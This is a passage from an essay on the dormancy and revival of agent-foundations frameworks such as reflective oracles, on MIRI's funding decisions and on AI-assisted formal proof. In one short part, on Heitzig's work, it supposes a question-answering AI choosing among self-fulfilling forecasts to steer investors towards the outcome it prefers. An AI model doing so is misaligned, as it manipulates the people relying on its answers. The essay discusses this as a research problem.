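- If $r$ is less than 0.5, $M$ outputs 1 more than half the time. The rule then requires the oracle always to answer 1, which would make $r$ equal to 1.
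- If $r$ is more than 0.5, $M$ outputs 1 less than half the time. The rule then requires the oracle always to answer 0, which would make $r$ equal to 0.
- If $r$ is 0.5, $M$ outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rule lets the oracle toss a coin, as it is already doing.

So the oracle must answer at random with even odds. If $M$ asked about 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.3, and $M$ would then output 1 with probability 0.7. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can satisfy the rule for all programs at once.

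A program can find each of another program's probabilities by asking whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to an interval of about a thousandth. The program avoids the endless loop because it doesn't need to run the other program.

The same trick works for decisions. Suppose an agent must choose between options 0 and 1, which would give it average payoffs of $u_0$ and $u_1$, both between 0 and 1. It builds a small program that outputs 1 with probability

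$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. If option 0 is worth 0.8 and option 1 is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.4, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes option 0.

In Matching Pennies, let 1 stand for heads, and suppose the first player chooses heads with probability $s$ and the second with probability $q$. The formula gives $q$ for the first player and $1 - s$ for the second. The first player therefore chooses heads if $q$ is above 1/2, and the second chooses heads if $s$ is below 1/2. These rules are consistent only if both choose heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle produces it.

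Some programs don't always finish. Suppose one outputs 1 with probability 30%, outputs 0 with probability 50% and otherwise runs forever. The oracle divides the missing 20% between the two outputs, so the probability it assigns to 1 is some fixed number between 30% and 50%. Every program then has a complete set of probabilities, and the ideal predictor becomes one of the programs it can predict.

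### The grain of truth problem

MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* announced the theory in April 2015. A year later the theory yielded a solution to game theory's well-known grain of truth problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using. They called this a grain of truth. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who believe that everyone's strategy comes from the class.

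This is easy for some small classes. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to defect. One such class contains the strategies that cooperate until a chosen day, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. A player who expects the other to defect on a certain day does best to defect one day earlier, and that strategy is also in the class.

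If a larger class is missing one player's best response, we can add it, but this changes what the other player should believe and therefore the other player's best response, which may now be missing too. Game theorists proved several results that seemed to rule out any general solution.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used the class of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. A program with the oracle can also compute a best response to these strategies, so the best responses belong to the class. MIRI described the result as a rigorous and general foundation for studying multi-agent dilemmas. Jan Leike included it in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). He and his co-authors also showed that an ordinary program can approximate a reflective oracle as closely as you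 like, although it can't compute how close the approximation is.

The solution avoids the earlier impossibility results because it uses randomness. One of those results assumes that any random strategy in the class can be imitated by a deterministic one that always picks an action the random one takes reasonably often. This assumption fails with a reflective oracle, because a strategy can go through a list of all programs and, on day $t$, do the opposite of what the oracle predicts for program $t$. Every deterministic program then disagrees with that strategy on at least one day.

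### The gap from 2016 to 2025

Leike's thesis is dated November 2016. The next known paper with new results on reflective oracles is *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, which Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Jessica Taylor posted in August 2025. Its title page is dated September 2024, and Wyeth has said that some of the results had been waiting for a while, so the gap may have been closer to eight years than nine.

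It is hard to be sure that nothing happened in between. Wyeth and colleagues' short history of the grain of truth problem goes straight from the 2016 paper to their own, and the Google researchers' list of earlier work on reflective oracles has the same gap. But both groups were interested in games and ideal agents and might have left out results on other uses. Researchers in agent foundations also publish a good deal in online posts, which are easy to miss. One missed post would not change the label, because the gap was so long that it would have taken at least two well-spaced results to prevent three years of silence. "Dormant" is therefore a reasonable description, but not a certain one.

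### The original authors return

Taylor helped write the original 2015 paper and Leike led the 2016 one, so the August 2025 paper was a revival by people who already knew the theory. By then Taylor was at the Median Group and Leike was at Anthropic. Their co-authors, Wyeth, a student at the University of Waterloo, and Hutter, who invented the ideal agent AIXI in 2000, had not helped write either earlier paper.

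In *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, Wyeth calls the new paper basically a "journal version" of the 2016 paper and says it mostly spells out definitions and algorithms that were left implicit in 2016. This description understates the case that the framework was revived, because the paper also contains new theorems.

One of them repairs the main result. Wyeth and colleagues write that the 2016 paper did not fully or correctly state and prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The 2016 paper concentrated on players who don't know what game they are playing. These players used Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random, giving likelier ones a better chance, and acts for a while as if it were true. Kalai and Lehrer's players simply chose the best response to their beliefs. The new paper proves that players who do this in a known repeated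 game will also come to play something close to a Nash equilibrium. The flaw went uncorrected in print for nine years, although two of the people best able to fix it were still active researchers.

The new version also extends the oracle so that it works with any finite list of symbols and can keep an agent's actions apart from its observations. The original dealt only with programs that output 0 or 1, so anyone modelling an agent with three possible actions had to translate them into strings of bits.

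The paper also answers a question that arose after 2016. In 2023 Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them all in advance. Their results required the agent's real strategy to be one of those it considered possible, but they hadn't found a class of strategies for which this was true. Reflective oracles provide such a class. Newer research had created a use for an old theory, much as it does with sleeping beauties.

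### What brought Google to reflective oracles

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google published in November 2025, starts from a practical problem with reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. Such systems usually rely on past experience, which is a good guide only if the world stays much the same. When several systems learn together, each one's world keeps changing because the others are learning. They need to predict each other, and each prediction depends on what the others predict.

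One of the Google authors later explained online that the team was mainly interested in learning among many agents. They had struggled to state a coherent theory of it, and a year of deeper study led them to AIXI and reflective oracles. They had also drawn on Kalai and Lehrer and on Demski and Garrabrant's survey. So the team took up the theory because it needed something the theory could do. This fits the evidence from software, where people who rescued abandoned projects most often did so because they were using them.

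The team could use reflective oracles without sharing MIRI's reasons for inventing them. The definition is a few lines long, the existence theorem had been published, and the 2016 paper had already connected the theory to a problem that game theorists recognised. The team had its own question, so it needed very little of the architects' judgement about what to try next.

Their agents treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else. Standard game theory recommends defecting in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, but an agent of this kind treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's. It expects the copy to cooperate if it cooperates, and so does better by cooperating.

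For this to work, each agent needs a grain of truth about a world that contains itself. Meulemans and colleagues provide this in two ways. They extend the existing theorems on reflective oracles to their agents, and call the results "minimal extensions" of the papers from 2015, 2016 and August 2025. They also define a new kind of oracle, for the Reflective Universal Inductor (RUI), and prove that it exists. This oracle answers questions about a single ideal predictor, such as whether, after a given history, the predictor gives the next bit a probability above $p$ of being 1. The predictor combines the forecasts of all programs that can consult the same oracle.

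| | Reflective oracle | RUI oracle |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions concern** | Any program with the oracle | One ideal predictor |
| **Programs that never finish** | The oracle shares out the missing probability arbitrarily | The missing probability is left out |
| **Starting beliefs** | Agents can have different ones | All agents have the same ones |
| **Questions per step** | No limit | A limit fixed before the program starts asking |
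| **Planning** | Can extend forever | A limited number of steps ahead |

The extensions are new results about reflective oracles, so they count modestly towards a revival. The RUI is a more original contribution but belongs to a different framework, which Wyeth has described as halfway between reflective oracles and logical induction. If others come to prefer the RUI, the paper will have helped to replace reflective oracles as well as revive them.

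### How independent was the Google team?

None of the 2015 or 2016 authors is on the Google paper. One of its authors wrote that the team had not known about the August 2025 paper because their work was mostly finished when it appeared. This suggests that the team learned the theory from the older publications.

The two 2025 papers were not completely independent. Hutter co-wrote both, so ideas could have passed from one to the other even if most of the Google team didn't know about it. Wyeth was also in contact with the team for a few months before it published. The finished paper cites the August one and describes its own construction of an ideal predictor from reflective oracles as similar.

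The idea of using reflective oracles therefore seems to have come from the published record, though some of the final mathematics benefited from the other group. The RUI is probably the most independent part. Meulemans and colleagues had to understand the old construction well enough to change it, and they could explain the trade-offs between versions. Naur would have expected this to be very difficult for people who had only documents. But reflective oracles are a favourable case, because their main idea fits on a page and Hutter knew the surrounding theory better than almost anyone.

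### A second generation

In August 2026 Damini Kusum completed a project on reflective oracles for the PIBBSS Fellowship, with Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar as mentors. It answers a question about rules that determine only part of a sequence. For example, every second bit might repeat the one before it, while the others follow no pattern that a program could produce. The basic form of Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this simple rule, but a modified version succeeds.

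Kusum proves that the ideal predictor based on reflective oracles learns such rules. The proof relies on the predictor being one of the programs it can predict.

1. Build a new hypothesis that follows the rule wherever the rule applies and copies the ideal predictor's own forecasts everywhere else.
2. A program with the oracle can calculate this hypothesis, so the predictor already gives it some weight.
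3. That weight limits how much worse the predictor's forecasts can be in total. If $\nu$ is the new hypothesis, $\xi$ the predictor and $x_t$ the bit at step $t$, then for every $n$

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{\nu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \le L$$

where $L$ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule, plus a constant.

The two forecasts are the same on the unpredictable bits, so those terms are zero. On the other bits, $\nu$ gives the right answer probability 1, so the sum grows by at least 1 each time the predictor gives that answer a probability of 1/2 or less. If $L$ is 100, this can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence is.

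This is better evidence of a lasting revival than the August 2025 paper alone. Kusum's main source for the oracle is that paper, and neither mentor wrote any of the original papers, so knowledge of the theory has passed to someone who did not learn it directly from its architects. But Wyeth, who had worked with two of the earlier authors, still connects Kusum to them.

### A similar problem without the framework

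A related paper from June 2026 shows how a problem can return without the framework earlier researchers built for it. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) considers an AI system that only answers questions, but whose answers may still affect the world. Suppose a company's founder asks how likely it is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. If the system says 10%, they stay away and the company has a 10% chance, but if it says 90%, they invest and the company has a 90% chance. Either answer is correct once given, so the system has to choose between them, and it could learn to choose the outcome it prefers.

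Reflective oracles have the same ambiguity. If the earlier program instead outputs whatever the oracle answers, the oracle can always answer 1, always answer 0 or toss a fair coin, and each choice satisfies the rule. Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities, and using a fixed rule to pick the smallest set that remains correct however people act on it.

This might be a useful way to choose among reflective oracles, but Heitzig doesn't develop it for that purpose. The paper builds on 1954 work by economists on public predictions and on a theorem about ordered sets, so it doesn't count as part of the revival.

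### Chu spaces and tiling agents

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are Chu spaces under a new name. It is safer to call his work a new use of an existing theory than a revival, because there is no good evidence that mathematicians had stopped working on Chu spaces before 2020. If they had, this would be an excellent example of an independent revival, since Garrabrant, like the Google team, applied published definitions to his own question, apparently without help from the people who had first studied them. The change of name can also hide the connection, because a search for recent work on Chu spaces could easily miss Garrabrant's posts.

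Demski's recent papers on tiling agents, which study when one agent can trust another, are hard to classify as a revival for different reasons. The 2016 logical induction paper had already dealt with a simple version of the question, and it is not clear that three years ever passed without progress. Even if they did, Demski was an insider when he returned to the problem. He has also been changing the assumptions behind it, so it is better described as a question than as a framework.

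### Revivals that fail

Successful revivals are much easier to find than failed ones. Someone who spends six months on an old theory and gets nowhere will usually publish nothing, and may not tell the original authors. Research on sleeping beauties has the same bias, because it counts a paper only after people start citing it.

The visible failures in agent foundations don't quite fit the definition. They include the attempts to rescue MIRI's 2017 programme and Garrabrant's brief return to frames in 2022, but the work had not been dormant for three years in either case.

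Software researchers can calculate a recovery rate because they have lists of both abandoned and rescued projects. Nobody has made a list of abandoned frameworks in agent foundations. It would have to include theories that hardly anyone remembers, which are probably the least likely to have been revived. Reflective oracles were also unusually easy to pick up, since they had a short definition, a proof that the object exists and an application to a famous problem in another field. Their return shows that a dormant framework can attract new researchers after almost a decade, but a typical one can't be expected to do the same.

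## Whether letting a programme lapse is a loss

Most dormant frameworks will probably never gain another result, and that may not matter much. Scientists regularly abandon ideas, often for good reasons. A funder who declined to rescue a programme in agent foundations could argue as follows.

1. The architect and the people who pay for a programme know more about it than anyone else.
2. They usually stop when it looks unpromising or too slow.
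3. Most dormant programmes were therefore not worth continuing.
4. Preserving one takes attention that researchers could give to something better.

This argument holds even if the abandoned work was good, because a programme can succeed and then have little left to offer. A MIRI employee who answered donors' questions online called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because it did a lot of good research and many of its ideas became basic to how people discuss agency. The employee also said that projects hardly ever work without an owner who has a clear and ambitious vision. If so, paying people to continue a programme after its architect has lost interest would usually waste money.

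### The argument from time

When MIRI parted with the team, its stated reason was that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected such research to produce significant results in time. A simple model shows how much force this reason has. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI with general human-level abilities arrives within nine years, which was the median forecast in MIRI's 2023 poll, and that every further nine years halves the chance that it still hasn't arrived. A programme that needs $L$ years of work then finishes in time with probability

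$$P = 2^{-L/9}$$

For one of Soares's imaginary 30-year programmes, this chance is about 10%, even if the research is certain to succeed eventually. If governments delayed AI by ten years, the chance would rise to 21%, and every other alignment programme would benefit too. An organisation that thought it could help bring about such a delay had good reason to spend its money and its leaders' time on that, even if it considered agent foundations the best theory available.

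### Who decides, and why people stop

Architects understand their own mathematics best, but they may not be able to predict how useful it will be to other people. The researchers who introduced reflective oracles could hardly have foreseen that a team at Google would need the theory years later for its work on reinforcement learning.

Architects and funders can also disagree. At MIRI the leaders lost hope while the researchers wanted to carry on, so the decision depended on the judgement of those who controlled the budget. The MIRI employee thought the institute was fairly good at estimating a project's chances, but gave no figures. Such estimates are hard to check once the money stops, because even a promising programme produces no results if nobody continues it.

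People also stop for other reasons. Garrabrant left logical induction because he wanted a better account of time, and he dropped his translation of factored sets into category theory because he kept changing his mind about the definitions. Demski lost months of research to job hunting and grant applications. Thurston left foliation theory while he still saw plenty of interesting questions in it. Departures and burnout explained some of the pauses that Malviya Thakur and colleagues studied in software projects. All of those projects later showed new activity, so probably few were hopeless.

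An architect's loss of interest is still some evidence about a programme's value. Garrabrant's dissatisfaction with Cartesian frames led him to factored sets, and other people have proved more new theorems about factored sets than about Cartesian frames. The field probably gained from the switch, although nobody has finished his theory of subagents.

### Too slow or wrong

An organisation that stops a programme for lack of time has more reason to keep the research usable than one that has found a fatal mistake in the programme's central idea. A programme that is only too slow becomes worth continuing as soon as the deadline moves or the work speeds up, but more time won't help if the central idea is wrong.

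Several readers of MIRI's announcement made a similar point. One replied that the halt in AI development that MIRI wants is useful only if people do something with the extra time. Such a person should want agent foundations to be ready when the pause begins. Another reader suggested maximising the product

$$\text{length of the delay} \times \text{rate of progress on alignment}$$

By this measure, doubling a pause from five years to ten gains nothing if research slows to half its speed. A third reader wanted the research ready for when AI systems could help complete it.

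The MIRI employee who answered them divided possible projects into four groups, according to whether they were alignment research and whether they would be valuable with or without a pause. The employee wrote that MIRI was open to all four, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations. This is a fair answer, since a pause can't make a bad programme good. But it seems to rest on a doubt about the research itself, whereas the announcement had mentioned only time. To judge that doubt, readers would need to know what the leaders thought was wrong with the research, which neither the announcement nor the employee explained.

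A pause might also begin suddenly, for example after a serious accident. If the people who understood the theory had changed careers by then, their successors could spend the first years of the pause learning what was already known in 2024.

### Kosoy's criticism of MIRI

Vanessa Kosoy thinks MIRI's decision did harm beyond the work it stopped funding. In her view, every serious approach to alignment depends on the broad aim of agent foundations, which is to create mathematical theory and tools for understanding agents. MIRI had pioneered and promoted this aim, and she says that when it "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any approach of this kind was doomed. She adds that MIRI's extreme pessimism saps people's motivation and makes it tempting to reason that if MIRI is right, everyone is doomed anyway, so they might as well assume MIRI is wrong.

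If Kosoy is right, one organisation's judgement can look like the judgement of a whole field. Suppose MIRI stops supporting the programme, a donor who trusts MIRI stops too, and two students who notice the lack of money choose another subject. An outsider sees four separate decisions, but only MIRI examined the research. Dormancy is then much weaker evidence against the programme than it seems.

Kosoy credits MIRI with important progress and is grateful for its past support of her work, but she thinks it missed an opportunity to do much more. She blames poor organisation, some groupthink, biases inherited from MIRI's founders, and a reluctance to learn from earlier research, which she attributes to hubris. When another reader asked which research MIRI had neglected, she named learning theory, complexity theory and control theory.

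These criticisms make MIRI's disappointment weaker evidence about the subject itself, because the slow progress of a team that ignores useful tools is little guide to how fast a better-prepared team would go. But they might also lower the value of what MIRI left behind, since specialists in learning theory may already have better versions of some of its ideas.

Kosoy leads a programme in the same field, so she has an interest in its reputation, and she does not say how many people MIRI discouraged. But she mostly felt uncomfortable discussing these problems while MIRI was paying her, although it never pressed her to keep quiet. Other researchers may feel the same about their funders, and if so, they disagree with decisions to stop more than the public record shows.

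She also calls MIRI's pessimism overconfident. She thinks our poor understanding of AI and agency is a good reason to worry, but also to stay uncertain about everything, including how much time is left. This uncertainty matters a great deal for slow programmes. In the earlier model, suppose the halving time is equally likely to be nine years or 36. The 30-year programme has a 10% chance of finishing in time in the first case and a 56% chance in the second, or 33% overall. Someone who is sure of the nine-year halving time would put the chance at only 10%.

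Kosoy wants theorists to have their own organisations, conferences and academic laboratories, and to work with people whose experiments test their theories. If there were several institutions, one funder losing hope would do less damage.

### Deaths and dismissals in other sciences

Economists have measured what happens to other sciences when they lose leading researchers. Sudden deaths are useful here because they happen whether or not the research is going well. An architect who resigns may be leaving because the research is going badly, which could also explain any later decline.

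Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 5,267 coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who had died suddenly. They compared nearly all the coauthors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators were still alive. The coauthors' output, counted in papers with more weight given to those in highly cited journals, fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. The drop took three or four years to become clear, perhaps because the coauthors were still using the dead scientists' last ideas.

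Azoulay and colleagues then tested several explanations. If the stars had mainly helped their coauthors to get grants, the coauthors of stars with links to funding panels should have lost the most, but they didn't. Coauthors at the star's own institution also lost no more than those elsewhere. Coauthors who worked on very similar topics did lose more, roughly a further tenth of their output. The economists concluded that the coauthors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas. The stars' papers were still available, so this is good evidence for Naur's and Thurston's view that publications contain only part of what an expert knows.

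Outsiders may gain when a field loses a leading researcher. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 star life scientists who had died while still active. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had worked to 31,142 subfields whose stars were alive. Each subfield consisted of the papers that a medical database lists as similar to one of the star's recent papers. After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never collaborated with the star published 8.6% more. The number of these outsiders' papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%.

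Most of the additional papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They wrote about its central topics but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. Most of the growth came from papers that didn't cite the star. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge such a dominant figure. Deliberate obstruction can't explain much of the effect, since only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on the panels that review government grant applications, and another three had edited journals. Thurston seems to have discouraged people from studying foliations in much the same way, by being so good at it.

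Someone in favour of letting a programme lapse can cite this as evidence that a field can benefit when it loses its leader. But Azoulay warned in Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) that nobody knows whether the newcomers were turning against the star, because the economists hadn't asked them. The newcomers also wrote more in the star's subfield and less in others, so science gained new directions but no additional papers. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that a dominant leader may help a new field, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on one another's work. Agent foundations is young and has few shared assumptions, so losing a leader may harm it more than it would an established part of biology.

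In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) studied dismissals rather than deaths, following the scientists who kept their posts after the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and "politically unreliable" academics in 1933. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians. Losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a physicist's output by about 13% and a chemist's by 16.5%, but only if the two had written a paper together in the previous four years. Losing colleagues in the same department had no measurable effect. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) reported that this was true even when those colleagues were outstanding. For MIRI's former researchers, this suggests that losing a shared employer might do little harm to their mathematics as long as they kept working together and could support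 themselves.

The effect on whole departments was larger and lasted longer. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2012) compared the dismissals with wartime bombing. Losing 10% of its scientific talent lowered a department's output by 0.21 standard deviations, about four times the effect of losing 10% of its buildings and equipment. Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still affected in 1980, when the data end, partly because the people they hired afterwards were not as good. A research programme also relies on its members to attract and train the next ones, so it could decline in the same way.

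Waldinger couldn't study the loss of coauthors in mathematics because mathematicians at the time rarely wrote together. Borjas and Doran provide more direct evidence in *Which Peers Matter?*, a study of Soviet mathematicians who stayed when many others emigrated after 1992. They found strong competition among people working on the same ideas, which suggests that a departure can make room for those who remain. But they also found that mathematicians benefited from working directly with very good colleagues. The evidence can therefore support both sides, since an architect's departure may help rivals but probably hurts collaborators.

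### A programme with three participants

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their 2019 findings to fields that are organised differently, and mention pure mathematics as one with exceptionally small teams. Size matters because the total grows only if other researchers' gains exceed the collaborators' losses. In the subfields they studied, collaborators wrote about 11% of the papers that were not the star's own. For every 100 such papers, the collaborators' 11 fall to about 9 after the star dies, but everyone else's 89 rise to about 97, so the total rises by about 5.

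Now suppose a programme consists of an architect and two collaborators, and the collaborators write 10 papers without the architect's help. The same percentages leave the collaborators with about 8 papers. Nobody else was writing any, so applying the 8.6% to everyone else's output still gives zero.

The two collaborators would probably lose much more than a fifth of their output. In the 2008 study, the average star had 47 coauthors. The typical coauthor had written one paper with the star, and the average gap since their last joint paper was about nine years. Someone who works full time on another person's programme, as Duleba has done on Wentworth's since leaving MIRI, depends on the architect far more than those coauthors depended on the star.

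Small size could also be an advantage. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that fields whose members mostly work alone may change direction more easily, and they found signs that a star's powerful former collaborators can keep outsiders away. A programme with three participants has no such circle, but it still needs outsiders who want to join. American medical schools alone employ more than 200,000 academics, many of whom could move into a neighbouring subfield and take their grants with them, while few people could do the same in agent foundations.

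These studies may exaggerate the loss when an architect changes subject, because a living architect can still answer questions. They may also exaggerate it when the architect leaves because the research is failing, since they measure what a field loses when it loses someone whose work was still productive, not the value of continuing a programme that its architect no longer believes in.

### Faster mathematics

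MIRI judged agent foundations too slow in 2024, when people still did nearly all mathematical research with little help from AI. By late 2026, AI agents had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and Alpöge had used Claude to produce the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Yates described. A programme that looked too slow in 2024 might therefore be fast enough now.

How much AI shortens a programme by speeding up proofs depends on how much of the work consists of proofs. Suppose a programme would take 30 years without AI, and AI makes proofs 100 times faster but nothing else. If proofs account for 20 of those years, they now take about ten weeks, and the whole programme takes 10.2 years. If proofs account for only three, the programme still takes about 27 years.

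But progress in AI also brings the deadline closer, and MIRI gave this as the reason for its growing pessimism. The table uses the earlier model to compare halving times of 9 and 4.5 years.

| Chance of finishing in time | Nine years | Four and a half years |
|---|---|---|
| **No help from AI (30 years)** | 10% | 1% |
| **Mostly proofs (10.2 years)** | 46% | 21% |
| **Mostly finding definitions (27 years)** | 12% | 2% |

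In this example, a programme that is mostly proofs has a better chance than before, even though its deadline has moved closer, while one that is mostly a search for definitions has a much worse chance.

Agent foundations is mostly a search for definitions, and work from 2026 gives only limited grounds for expecting AI to speed up the search. Kallel and El Louadi left the final decision about definitions to a human, and Trammell thought that having to do some steps in order could slow research even after machines took it over.

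Fast proofs might still help indirectly. Garrabrant offered three candidate definitions for extending factored sets to infinite sets. A mathematician with a good AI system could find out within days what each implies and discard any that led to absurd results. A person would still have to decide which results were absurd, but could do so many times a year instead of once.

AI could also reduce what is lost when a programme lapses. If a system can learn a framework from its papers in an afternoon, a funder can wait until somebody needs the theory and pay for new theorems then. But this works only for what the papers contain. If the architect never wrote down which definitions failed and why, the system may have to repeat those failures, and the architect will remember less about them every year.

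## What it takes to preserve a framework

To preserve a framework, someone has to record enough of it for a stranger to resume the research. There are five things to record, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest:

1. the statements and proofs
2. explanations of them
3. the open problems
4. the purpose of the definitions, and the alternatives that the architect rejected
5. the judgement about what to try next

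Any competent mathematician can work on the proofs, and AI systems now do most of that work. The architect's judgement is much harder to write down, and the surest way to pass it on seems to be for someone to work with the architect for years.

### Statements and proofs

The easiest step is to collect the definitions in one place. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* does this, listing each special frame with a small picture, its definition and its role in the algebra. Such a list helps a reader who has forgotten what a symbol means, but it can't show that the theorems are true.

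Formalisation can preserve a framework. In 2021 DeepMind published Ramana Kumar's formalisation of Cartesian frames in HOL ("higher-order logic"), the proof checker he had mentioned at Garrabrant's talk. It follows the sequence of Garrabrant's posts, so a reader can compare the formal theory with the informal one.

To formalise a theory like this, someone first defines a frame as a bundle of worlds, options, environments and a function. They then state each theorem in those terms and write a script that specifies which earlier results the proof checker should use, until nothing is left to prove.

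The checker rejects a proof that omits a necessary condition. Garrabrant's theorem about control and observation requires the environment to have at least one possible state, a condition that a human reader might overlook. The theorem is false without it. If an agent has options but its environment has no possible states, none of the agent's rows contains any worlds. The agent then controls and observes every fact, because no world can contradict either claim.

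The HOL version comes with a warning that its scripts may break as the prover's libraries change. If someone renames a result or alters an automatic method, a script that relied on it can fail even though the theorem is still true. Unlike a proof on paper, a formal proof is software that needs maintenance. The simplest protection is to store the exact version of the prover and its libraries with the scripts.

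### How AI changed the cost

Formalisation used to take far too much work for a small field. Fifteen people spent six years formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem, an important part of the classification of finite simple groups, according to a Chinese newspaper report, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). In the first seven months of 2026, a team based mainly at Tsinghua University used AI to formalise the same theorem and three others that build on it.

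AI systems needed much more supervision at first. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how an early version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". By January 2026, *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* reported formalising much of a standard topology textbook with a little-known proof checker, for about $100 in subscription fees.

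*Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes a complete formalisation of the same textbook in a better-known system. People stepped in mainly to correct the AI's bad habits, such as choosing the easy goals first. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, had thousands of AI agents formalise a graduate textbook in parallel, and estimated that this cost no more than hiring a team of human experts would have. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of 13 million lines, with 29,500 intermediate theorems, that Claude wrote largely on its own.

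| Material | Who did the work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson theorem | 15 people | 6 years |
| Feit–Thompson theorem and three others | AI, with people deciding doubtful points | 7 months |
| Topology textbook, all 39 sections | AI, about 83% automated | 24 working days |
| Combinatorics textbook, over 500 pages | 30,000 AI agents | 1 week |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude | 11 days |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff | 24 days |

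Verifying software now takes less effort too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

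The theory of Cartesian frames is only twelve posts long, so an AI system could probably formalise all of it again in a few days. It could also repair Kumar's scripts when a library changes, or translate them for another prover. Formal proofs still need maintenance, but lack of money is no longer a good reason not to formalise a framework in agent foundations.

### What a checked proof leaves out

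Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that an AI system's tendency to make things up doesn't matter when it writes proofs, because the checker will reject any invalid one. This is nearly right, although Lean's developers had to fix a flaw in its checker in 2026. The greater danger is that the AI has correctly proved something other than what people think it has.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone might write in Lean that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$,

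$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still accepts it as meaningful.

People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A statement that claims too little is more dangerous, because its proof will succeed. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw the Lean files might easily have assumed so.

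Long definitions make this harder to check. In Axiom's version of the classification, the definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the Xena blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that these are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If a definition misdescribed one of the groups, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false.

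Agent foundations can't rely on this kind of evidence, because a bad definition of an agent can still lead to true theorems. Under Garrabrant's definition of a subagent for factored sets, the outside world counts as a subagent of the committee that decides whether to build a bridge. A proof checker would accept this result because it follows from the definition.

Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic asked the same blogger to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A framework in agent foundations would be far smaller, but whoever stores its proofs should make sure that an ordinary computer can check them.

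Formalisation can also expose mistakes that only an expert can easily repair. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where it had to depart from the published proof of the classification. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news article, Axiom repaired it with help from Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, using ideas Solomon published in 1976. This is a reason to formalise a theory while the people who built it can still answer questions.

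### Explanations that strangers can learn from

Alignment researchers use "distillation" to mean explaining existing research so that newcomers can learn and use it. Wache's illustrated guide to factored sets is an example, and Duleba's planned write-up of Wentworth's ideas would be another. Mathematicians have attempted this on a much larger scale.

Making Freedman's proof accessible took two attempts. The first was a book he published with Frank Quinn in 1990, but Quanta Magazine reports that it assumed background knowledge almost nobody had. People who already understand a proof often can't tell what a newcomer is missing.

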